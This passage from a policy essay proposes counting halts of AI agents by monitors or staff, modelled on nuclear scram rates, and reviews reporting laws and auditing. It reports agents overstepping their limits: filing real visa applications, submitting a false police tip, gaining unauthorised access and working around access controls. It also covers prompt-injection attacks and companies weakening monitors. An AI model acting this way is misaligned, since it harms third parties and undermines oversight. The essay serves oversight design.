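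Nuclear-style thresholds also have supporters. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that draws on nuclear risk limits, oversight and incident reporting, and OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a workshop on thresholds that included people from the nuclear industry. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the NRC's limit on the expected frequency of core meltdowns as a model for limits on AI risk. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would sort AI models into hazard levels as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities. These thresholds apply to how dangerous a model is or how much risk it adds, and none uses a count of demands on safeguards.

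The indicator below takes from these works the grouping of incidents by cause, the reaction to an abnormal rate and the attention to near misses. The event it counts, the counting rules and the bands are new, adapted from the reactor scheme. Numbers in the examples are hypothetical unless they come from a source.

### The event

An indicator for AI safeguards could count several kinds of events. Refused requests are plentiful, but their number depends mostly on what people ask for. Reports of damage come too late. The closest match to a scram is a halt, an order from an automatic monitor or a staff member that stops a running agent. Stopping a system matters most when it is an agent, because agents act directly through digital tools. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* likewise attributes incidents to agents' real-time actions.

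Such halts already happen. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of guidance for software developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system can stop the conversation if it detects that the agent may have misread its instructions. OpenAI warns that a flag does not prove the agent did anything wrong, but an indicator can still count it, just as a scram counts even when a spurious signal causes it.

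Company staff could classify most halts by asking three questions:

1. Could the agent affect real systems or real data?
2. Did a monitor or a responsible member of staff order the whole task to stop?
3. Was the stop an intended part of a test or drill that the company had recorded beforehand?

A halt counts if the answers are yes, yes and no. Blocking a single action while the agent carries on does not count, just as a runback does not count as a scram. Blocked actions could have their own companion indicator, like the one for unplanned power changes.

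The indicator also needs a rule for counting pauses. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that some users can review a paused chat and let it continue, while others cannot, for example on a mobile device. Both kinds of pause should count, because the difference depends on the product and has little to do with the agent. A company could also publish how many halted tasks users resumed, which would show roughly how often the monitor raised false alarms, though some users will resume tasks they should have left stopped.

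The order to stop is the demand, so it should count even if the agent keeps running. According to OpenAI's guidance, registering a block does not confirm that execution stopped. Failed orders need a separate count because they correspond to a reactor that does not shut down when it should. The record should also include whether the worrying action was already complete. The OpenAI system runs alongside the agent and does not hold each action for approval, so a halt can come too late.

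#### Tests and drills

The indicator should exclude halts made during drills, because companies need to be free to practise. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends that companies with the most advanced arrangements for agent recovery test their emergency procedures continuously through drills. If halts during drills counted, the safest companies might have the worst rates.

But a blanket exclusion for tests would leave out important events. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic, an AI developer, asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. Anthropic was testing the model, but nobody had planned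 for it to file anything with the government.

The exclusion should therefore cover only the halt that a test was designed to produce. If a drill plan calls for staff to stop an agent at noon, that halt is excluded, but if a monitor stops the agent at 11 a.m. for reaching a live website, the halt counts. Reactor staff apply the same distinction to scrams during planned tests. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records, similarly separates bounded security tests from the 380 records in which an agent acted.

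#### Halts by staff

The reasons for counting manual scrams also apply to AI agents. A count of only automatic stops would be easy to manipulate and would leave out problems that people notice but monitors don't detect.

People often interrupt agents for ordinary reasons, which makes a comparable indicator difficult to design. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's study of interruptions in its coding agent. New users interrupted about 5 percent of work steps, and experienced users around 9 percent. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each step in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking every step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

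These figures make it hard to accept the common reading that a rising rate of human intervention is an early warning of degrading capabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it. The rate may rise for that reason, but it could also rise because users have become better supervisors.

A workable rule would count a halt by a person only if that person's job includes overseeing agents and the halt was for a reason on a published list, such as the agent accessing data outside its task. A programmer who stops an agent to change the colour of a button would not add to the count. Companies should report automatic and staff halts separately as well as together, so that outsiders can see whether one is replacing the other.

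The objection that counting manual shutdowns makes people hesitate would apply to this rule too. At a company with few halts, one more could cross the threshold, so employees would have much the same incentive to hesitate as reactor operators. Employees at a company with thousands of halts would not have this incentive, because no single halt would matter to the indicator, though managers could still discourage halts in general.

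#### Many halts from one cause

A reactor can scram only once before operators restart it, but a company may run thousands of copies of the same agent. If a website changes its login page and confuses all of them, the monitor might trigger 3,000 halts in an hour. Counting each halt separately would make a small fault look like a major safety failure.

Grouping halts by root cause, as Gomez and colleagues propose for incidents, would solve this but would also give the company much discretion. It could argue for a lower count, as Entergy did when it asked to merge two of Grand Gulf's scrams. A mechanical rule would be safer. Halts could count as one episode if they involve the same agent version, the same tool or website and the same category of alert, and occur within 24 hours of the first. A recurrence after that would start a new episode, so a company that failed to fix a fault would keep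 adding to its count. If a monitor had halted the agent at each of the 20 visa applications, the rule would have produced at least two episodes, one in May and one in August.

Grouping can also hide scale. Gomez and colleagues describe an image generator that produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Each image might rate as moderate harm, but the combined harm was severe. The company should publish the raw number of halts beside the number of episodes, and any episode with more than, say, 100 halts should get its own review. The threshold would apply to episodes. The examples below call these "halts" for short.

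### Measuring exposure

The counterpart of a critical hour is an agent-hour, an hour in which one agent is working and a monitor could order it to stop. Ten agents working for an hour add ten agent-hours. Time an agent spends waiting for a person or a slow program should not count, because otherwise a company could lower its rate by leaving idle agents switched on.

The denominator has to exclude hours in which no monitor could act, which are hard for an outsider to estimate. OpenAI's system can stop some requests made through one of its programming interfaces, can only send alerts about others, and does not cover a second interface, Chat Completions. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model, describes monitoring of all external use in which the model works with tools. The two statements may be consistent, but an outsider cannot tell from them how many hours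 to count. Even less is public about monitoring inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that developers do not disclose what share of their own agents' activity they monitor. A company could improve its halt rate by moving its riskiest agents outside the monitor's reach, so companies should have to publish their unmonitored hours too.

An agent-hour is also a less stable unit than a critical hour, because models get faster. Suppose agents complete 100,000 tasks at four hours each, with nine halts. The rate is 2.25 per 100,000 agent-hours. A new version then does the same tasks in two hours each, again with nine halts. The rate doubles to 4.5, although the agents are no more likely to go wrong on any task.

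Agent-hours are probably the best single denominator, because computers log them automatically and nobody has to decide where one task ends. Tasks vary too much in size, from renaming a file to rebuilding a database. Steps are no better, because one version may combine several actions that another takes separately. Publishing the number of tasks alongside the hourly rate would let readers tell whether a high rate reflects a faster model or a more troublesome one.

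### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company's agents run for 400,000 hours in four quarters, and monitors or staff halt them nine times for nine unrelated reasons. The formula follows the scram rate:

$$\text{halt rate} = \frac{\text{halts} \times 100{,}000}{\text{agent-hours}} = \frac{9 \times 100{,}000}{400{,}000} = 2.25$$

Suppose the first threshold is 3.0, as in the reactor scheme, and any higher rate is White. The number has no special meaning for AI. The company is Green and would stay Green with 12 halts, which give a rate of exactly 3.0, but a thirteenth would turn it White.

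As with reactors, the rate needs a minimum exposure, or a single halt could push it over the threshold. One halt in fewer than 33,333 agent-hours gives a rate above 3.0, so the minimum must be at least that high. Companies would reach that minimum quickly. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If each of those hours counted as one agent-hour, 32 people would generate about 33,000 in a year, and 385 people would generate 400,000.

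But that floor is too low for a reliable indicator. A company with 50,000 agent-hours and a true long-run rate of 2.25 would have a 31 percent chance of a second halt within a year, which would turn it White. At 400,000 hours the chance of a false alarm is still about 12 percent. It falls to about 5 percent at a million hours, which would be a better minimum.

### When the count runs to thousands

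Large developers would be well above any such floor. Anthropic's study drew on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. If each person used an agent for 20 hours a week, they would generate about 244 million agent-hours a year and, at the hypothetical rate of 2.25 halts per 100,000 agent-hours, about 5,500 halts. The table assumes that halts occur independently at that rate.

| Agent-hours in a year | Expected halts | Range of rates that chance would usually produce | Chance of exceeding 3.0 |
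|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 9 | 1.0 to 3.75 | 12% |
| 4 million | 90 | 1.8 to 2.7 | About 0.1% |
| 40 million | 900 | 2.1 to 2.4 | Almost nil |
| 244 million | About 5,500 | 2.2 to 2.3 | Almost nil |

Chance explains much of the year-to-year variation in a reactor's scram rate, but it has little effect on a large count of independent AI halts. Grouping halts into episodes makes the assumption of independence more realistic. If 900 raw halts came from 18 faults that each stopped 50 agents, the total would vary about as much as a count of 18, with a standard deviation of 24 percent of the average instead of 3 percent.

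Once chance is small, other influences dominate:

- **Traffic.** Suppose coding agents have one halt per 100,000 hours and agents that manage databases have six. A company that splits its hours 75 to 25 has an overall rate of 2.25. If customers shift towards database work until the split is even, the rate rises to 3.5 and turns White, though neither kind of agent has got worse.
- **Definition.** If users resume a third of 900 halted tasks and the company stops counting those, its rate drops from 2.25 to 1.5 overnight.
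- **Model version.** OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. If halts fell in proportion, a count of 900 would drop to 450, about fifteen times the standard deviation expected from chance.
- **The monitor.** A more sensitive monitor orders more halts for the same behaviour. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a safeguard that allows or blocks what agents do, warns that block rates are not estimates of its false positives or false negatives. To estimate those, someone has to check a sample of decisions independently.

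A large company's rate would be very precise, but it could still be misleading if the kind of work or the counting rules changed. The NRC can mostly ignore this problem because the definition of a scram has barely changed since 2000 and a reactor does the same job every year. An AI indicator would need separate rates for major kinds of work and a record of every change to the model, the monitor and the counting rules.

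When a company replaces its monitor, it could run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a few weeks and publish both counts. *Persona Guardrail* already records where a trial policy disagrees with the one in force, so the technique is practical. Statisticians do much the same when they change the basket of goods in a price index.

#### A year may span several models

The NRC uses four quarters because one quarter contains too few scrams. For AI, four quarters could cover several models. Suppose an old model has a halt rate of 1.5 for three quarters and its replacement has a rate of 6.0 in the fourth. With equal hours in each quarter, the annual rate is 2.6 and the company is rated Green, even though the current model's rate is twice the threshold. If the old model's rate were 4.0 and the new model's 2.0, the annual rate would be 3.5, which would trigger an inspection over a model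 the company had already replaced.

Large companies can use less than a year of data. A company that runs 40 million agent-hours a year, at a rate of 2.25 halts per 100,000 agent-hours, would expect 75 halts a month, enough to show a doubling clearly. The window could instead be a fixed amount of exposure, such as each model's last four million agent-hours, which would make it shorter for heavily used models. A separate four-quarter rate for the whole company would show whether it keeps releasing models that need stopping.

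### Ways to set the threshold

The NRC chose a threshold that left about 95 percent of the industry in Green. A regulator copying this method would need at least 20 comparable units, since one unit in 20 is 5 percent. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, so the threshold would just single out the worst of them.

Even 20 units are barely enough. If they were a random sample from a larger population, there would be a 36 percent chance that all of them fell below the population's 95th percentile. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take 59 units. Treating each large customer as a unit would provide enough units, but a hospital and a software company use agents very differently. Customers of the same developer also share its models and monitors, so they are not fully independent.

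A threshold based on risk does not require many companies. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes how a developer could assign probabilities to each step of a harmful scenario and calculate how strong its safeguards must be to keep the risk acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes AI safety work for mostly failing to establish what level of risk its assurances should meet.

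For halts, the missing piece is the link to harm. Suppose a regulator will tolerate one serious harm per ten million agent-hours. The acceptable halt rate then depends on how many serious harms get past the safeguards for each halt they order:

| Serious harms per halt | Acceptable halts per 100,000 agent-hours |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 200 |

Nobody has the data to choose between these rows, and the threshold differs 400-fold from the top row to the bottom. The reactor models also gave widely different results, but tests of pumps and valves could at least provide estimates of how often those parts fail. AI companies could start collecting the missing data by recording the share of halts that came after the damaging action was complete.

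An indicator could also compare an agent with its own recent past. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes an alarm that smooths each new measurement, giving it a weight of 25 percent, and checks several measures together over a rolling window of 80. The settings aim for a false alarm about 1 percent of the time, or roughly four a year if the alarm ran once a day. This would work well inside a company, where engineers want to know about sudden changes. It is a poor basis for regulation, because if an agent got worse slowly, its baseline would get worse too, and the alarm could miss the decline.

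The regulator could collect data for a year without consequences, then set a provisional threshold for each major kind of work and announce a date for reviewing it. These thresholds would be partly arbitrary, as the NRC's threshold of 3.0 was. Gomez and colleagues are right that agreed definitions have to come first. They warn that if developers set their own baselines, these will diverge without anyone examining why. A year of trial reporting would also reveal disputes about the definitions before any consequences depended on them.

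### Severe halts and a graded response

A halt rate gives an agent that opened the wrong folder the same weight as one that deleted a hospital's records. The NRC's flowchart for complicated scrams suggests a remedy, a short list of conditions of which any one makes a halt severe:

- The agent had already done something that nobody could undo.
- It had knowingly gone far beyond its task.
- It had tried to conceal what it was doing.
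- The first order to stop had failed.

The second and third conditions adapt the scoring in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the research organisation METR. It collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention and rates each for overreach and deception. Applying both conditions requires judgement, so companies and regulators would argue about them far more than about the basic count.

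A fixed yearly allowance, like the NRC's for complicated scrams, would not work for companies whose exposure can differ by a factor of several hundred. Each severe halt should get its own review instead. Companies should also report a few kinds of event to the authorities immediately rather than wait for the quarterly figure. Among such events, Gomez and colleagues list help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and the developer losing control of the model.

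The response could then rise in steps:

| Band | What puts a company there | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A rate of 3.0 or lower | The company publishes its halts and hours |
| White | A rate above 3.0 | The company analyses the causes, and outside examiners review its work |
| Yellow | A White rate that persists after a correction, or severe halts with a shared cause | Examiners investigate for themselves, and the company gives its agents no new powers until they finish |

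The table has no Red band because nobody yet knows what halt rate would be unacceptable. An arbitrary threshold would be as useless as the reactor indicator's threshold of 25 scrams, which no reactor will ever reach. The regulator would need the power to stop a dangerous deployment, but that power should not depend on the halt rate.

The steps would also have to be faster than the NRC's, which can take nearly five months to produce a formal letter, because an AI company could replace the model in that time. Thirty days for the company's analysis would be more suitable. If a government adopted hazard levels for models, it could set a lower threshold for the more dangerous ones.

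### What the count could offer

Halts would draw attention to a problem before anyone was hurt, which current rules often fail to do. Gomez and colleagues found that reporting duties under both the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI mostly begin only after harm occurs. In 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to GovAI, Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. If a monitor had halted those agents, the halt would have been counted regardless of the damage that followed.

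The indicator could also show a change early. A company with 40 million agent-hours a year and a rate of 2.25 halts per 100,000 agent-hours expects about 17 halts a week. If the weekly count doubled to 35 after a new model was introduced, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Engineers would know within a week that something had changed, and could then investigate the cause. They might find a fault, or they might find that customers had started giving the agents harder work.

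A public rule agreed in advance would give companies and outsiders the same certainty as the NRC's thresholds do, and it would bind the regulator too. An AI regulator could easily repeat the NRC's mistake at Davis-Besse by paying less attention to a developer known for taking safety seriously. With a fixed threshold, that developer would get the same review as any other company whose agents had to be stopped too often.

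## What AI oversight would need before thresholds could work

A threshold for halts would work only if companies counted them honestly and in the same way. The NRC can largely trust scram counts because it has an agreed counting manual with a forum for disputes, event reports that would expose a scram missing from the count, and inspectors stationed at every plant. It also has staff to send to a plant when its scram rate turns White, and it publishes the results. In December 2026, AI regulators had little of this.

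### What AI developers have to report

A company has to report a reactor scram even if it did no damage, but AI reporting laws mostly apply only after serious harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that train the largest AI models. They must report "critical safety incidents", which the act as passed limits to four kinds:

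- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

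Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it covers models that try to defeat a safeguard but not cases where a safeguard works. Brookings explains that companies have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat. According to the statutory text on Counsel Stack, the report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. It need not include the number of halts or hours of operation.

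New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The wording that IRMI quotes requires the same four items, but Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that companies will have only 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

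In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. The act defines these incidents by the harm they cause, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Applies from |
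|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code | August 2025 |

None of the three requires a regular count of demands on safeguards. The EU code comes closest, because it says a report on a serious incident should describe any related patterns from the company's monitoring, which may include aggregate data on near misses. But a company that has no serious incident never has to send that data.

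California already has a reporting channel that could include a count of halts. The bill text posted by the law firm Sidley requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. These summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The state could ask developers to report halts and agent-hours in the same filing, though it would probably need new legislation.

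Nobody could use event reports to detect missing halts unless the reports covered a wider range of events. If a company left 100 halts out of its count and none had led to serious harm, no public agency would have a second set of records to check the count against. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face breach, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

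### No shared rules for counting

No AI regulator has a counterpart to NEI 99-02 or to the meetings that settle disputes about it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review some definitions in the state's AI law every year, but the law firm Fisher Phillips lists only those that determine which models and developers the law covers. New York is better placed to write a counting manual, because the RAISE Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules.

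One developer's figures show how much a manual would have to settle. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) found three. Anthropic later discovered that this search had missed some transcripts, one of which contained the fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. That search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

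Anthropic did not publish a rate, but its figures allow at least three:

| Transcripts used as the denominator | Cases | Cases per 100,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 from cybersecurity tests with possible internet access | 3 | 2.1 |
| 9.2 million flagged for closer review | 4 | 0.04 |
| 481 million in the wider search | 4 | 0.0008 |

The highest rate is about 2,500 times the lowest. The smallest denominator is the closest equivalent to critical hours, because it counts only runs in which this kind of break-in was thought possible. But a company could choose the largest and defend it as the most thorough search. A manual would need to specify the denominator before anyone knew which one gave the most flattering result.

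### Checking the count from inside

Unlike a reactor scram, a halt may be recorded only in the company's own logs, and even those records can be missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled the blocking and logging of dangerous requests on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access, and the filters did not run on this traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. These were mostly conversations, not agent tasks, but a halt count with the same fault would have been zero, which an outsider could easily have mistaken for good news.

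Comparing two complete sets of records would be quicker than picking records at random. At the hypothetical rate of 2.25 halts per 100,000 agent-hours, an examiner picking at random would have to go through about 44,000 hours of work to find one halt. The examiner could instead compare the monitor's orders to stop with the list of terminated tasks kept by the computers that run the agents. The company would have to explain any task that ended abruptly without a matching order in the monitor's log. The check would be stronger where another company owned the computers and kept the list of terminated tasks.

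Matching records cannot reveal harmful actions that no monitor noticed, so someone has to search the transcripts for them. Outside scrutiny seems to help. While preparing material to share with METR, Anthropic itself found the transcripts that its first search had missed.

No current US law puts government inspectors inside AI companies. The final RAISE Act dropped an earlier requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Massachusetts may go further, as its Senate voted in July to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. But the House version has no such provision, and the chambers have until 5 January to agree, as Mendelsohn explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

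### Who would respond, and what the public would see

California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties for violations. Neither has inspectors like the NRC's, who have years of experience at particular plants. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere. New York will charge large developers to fund its new office, much as the NRC bills plants for inspections. The European Commission has broader powers under the AI Act and can demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine companies. None of these regulators has an equivalent of the Action Matrix, from which a company could learn in advance what a rising count would lead to.

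The rules on publication are weaker still. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. From 2027 the state will publish an annual report with the companies' names removed. Readers will be able to tell whether incidents are becoming more common across the industry, but they won't be able to identify a company that has too many, as the NRC's thresholds are meant to do for reactors.

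Some secrecy is reasonable, because an incident report could show attackers how to get past a safeguard, and a company may report more candidly if it expects confidentiality. Publishing the number of halts each quarter carries much less of that risk.

Outsiders can notice when a company fails to publish safety information it promised, but they cannot detect a halt that the company does not report this way. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a September 2026 complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control, and might have broken SB 53.

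### Three proposals in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the bills, launched in July with independent audits, incident reporting, and uniform standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved eleven AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act,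 and Jay Obernolte, who led the original with her, has not formally joined the new version. The act sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations. These could audit a halt count, provided the regulator gave them access to logs and considered who hired them, since a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one.

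The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, who had announced its outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The NRC's resident inspectors also work on site, but they watch a plant while it runs. Halts happen after deployment, so the evaluators would also need continuing access to the monitor's logs.

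The draft may provide a legal basis for that access. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A regulator could reasonably argue that it cannot check whether companies meet those levels without knowing how often people and monitors stop agents.

Most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028, and large developers may replace their models several times before then. The present Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

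Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If those contracts included access to halt logs, the auditors could start testing rules for counting halts in 2027 without waiting for a new law.

### The false police tip

During a test on the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form as if it were a witness, naming a real street from the case page, and submitted the form.

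The test's instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out forms in general. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the police department's email system sent the notification about the tip to spam, and nobody read it. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

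Anthropic published the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with others in which models exploited a server flaw, worked around a fee or access token, or used URL shorteners to get past a tool's limits. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. That is true of the outcome in Philadelphia, but it depended on the police spam filter and review rules, since nothing at Anthropic had stopped the tip.

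Faster reporting rules would have helped little. Of the 81 days between the tip and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Legal deadlines start at discovery, so even New York's 72-hour limit could have shortened the delay by only six days. The tip would almost certainly not have required a report under any current law, because it caused no serious harm.

#### What a quarterly count would have recorded

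A halt count for July to September would have missed the tip because no monitor or member of staff ordered the agent to stop. If a monitor was running and did not react, the test would have added agent-hours without a halt, so the failure would have made Anthropic's rate look slightly better.

If no monitor could have stopped the agent, those hours would have gone into the separate figure for unmonitored work. A regulator who saw thousands of unmonitored hours on live websites in that figure would have had a reason to ask questions before anything went wrong.

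The count might have included one related event. According to the police, Anthropic terminated the automated testing process on 28 September. If an agent was running then, the termination could count as a halt by staff, ten weeks after the action that prompted it. A company could argue that it was closing a test programme, not stopping an agent, and without a forum for disputes it would decide the question itself.

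Quarterly counts are for finding patterns, and even a perfect one would have come too late to warn the police, who needed a phone call. On the NRC's timetable, third-quarter data is due by 21 October, twelve days after Anthropic's report came out.

The October report doesn't show patterns. It omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected, as Rijo points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026). A reader cannot tell whether the false tip was one bad run in a hundred or one in ten million. A quarterly report would at least have included the operating hours.

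An outside test of another model did provide a denominator. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published by Anthropic. That is 21 percent, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 35 percent. The rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, but anyone could repeat the test on a later model and compare the results.

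The tip suggests reporting a second figure alongside the halt count, the number of harmful actions a company discovers after the fact and how long each took to find. This figure would have been the more informative of the two. The false tip took 72 days to find. The fourth cybersecurity case took place in January, and Anthropic found it in August. A company that searched harder would find more, so it would also need to report how many transcripts it had searched.

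Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring tools work reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Each intervention would count as a halt unless it was the planned result of a test, so improving its safeguards would have raised Anthropic's halt count.

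### Objections to penalising the count

#### Attackers can raise it

Some halts depend on what people outside the developer do. An attacker can plant text on a web page that an agent mistakes for instructions, and a good monitor will stop the agent when it tries to follow them. This raises the developer's halt rate even though the developer may have done nothing wrong.

The reactor scheme has a mild form of this problem, since scrams caused by the 2003 blackout counted too. It is milder because a blackout does not single out plants close to the White threshold, whereas a rival or a prankster could single out an AI company close to its own threshold.

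Counting halts from the same cause within 24 hours as one would protect the hypothetical developer with nine halts in 400,000 agent-hours from a burst of identical attacks. But an attacker who triggered one halt a day for four days would still raise the count to 13 and turn the developer White. A developer with 900 halts in 40 million agent-hours could have about 300 more before turning White, so the danger is mainly to smaller companies.

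The count should include halts caused by attacks, because safeguards are meant to resist attacks and excluding these halts would give companies a strong reason to blame attackers for every halt. They should be published as a separate category, and examiners should be able to close a case quickly if the company responded well. A company that was not at fault would still lose some time, which is tolerable if crossing the threshold leads to a review rather than a fine.

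#### A stricter monitor triggers more halts

Suppose the agents of two companies each attempt 1,000 harmful actions in 40 million hours. One company's monitor stops 900 of them and the other's stops 300. Their halt rates are 2.25 and 0.75 per 100,000 hours. The second company looks safer because its rate is a third of the first's, even though 700 harmful actions got through its monitor and only 100 got through the first company's.

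Reactors could have the same problem, since a protection system set to trip at a smaller disturbance will trip more often. But a plant's licence fixes the important settings, and the company needs the NRC's approval to change them. An AI developer can adjust its monitor at any time without telling anyone, so the objection matters much more for AI.

A regulator can correct for strictness if it knows what share of harmful actions each monitor catches. Dividing the number of halts by that share estimates how many harmful actions the agents attempted. In the example, 900 ÷ 0.9 and 300 ÷ 0.3 both equal 1,000, so the two companies' agents attempted the same number of harmful actions, and the halt counts differ only because the monitors do. Real counts also include false alarms, which examiners would have to estimate from a sample and subtract before dividing.

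Examiners could measure the share of harmful actions a monitor stops by planting such actions in a company's traffic and recording how many get stopped. With 300 planted actions, a monitor that stops 90 percent on average would usually stop between 260 and 280, compared with between 226 and 254 for one that averages 80 percent. These ranges don't overlap, so a few hundred tests would be enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

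#### A penalised count rewards weak detection

The most serious objection is that a company can lower its halt rate by making its monitor less sensitive. Reactor regulators have seen this kind of incentive in the disputes over manual scrams and maintenance backlogs.

This problem is worse for AI for two reasons. A company that weakened a reactor's protection system would risk its own multibillion-dollar plant, whereas an AI monitor that fails to raise alarms may mostly endanger other people, as in Philadelphia. Weakening a monitor is also easy to pass off as an improvement, because users do complain about false alarms.

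Companies would still have an incentive to manipulate their halt counts if the regulator collected data for a year before applying any consequences. If they expected the regulator to base its thresholds on that year's data, they could run unusually sensitive monitors, report many halts and obtain a lenient threshold. They could then make the monitors less sensitive and stay Green for years.

Planted actions are the best available way to discourage companies from weakening their monitors, because a weakened monitor would detect fewer of them. A regulator could penalize a poor detection score more heavily than a high halt rate, so that a company would lose more than it gained by weakening its monitor. The tests would have to stay secret and change often, or companies would tune their monitors to pass them. Examiners would also tend to plant the kinds of harm they had already thought of, and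 few would have thought of harms such as a false witness statement on a police website.

A regulator that cannot run such tests could still publish halt counts for information, but it should not attach a threshold to them. Without independent tests, an AI company could get credit for fewer halts by changing a setting, whereas a reactor company that wants fewer scrams has little choice but to prevent the upsets that cause them.
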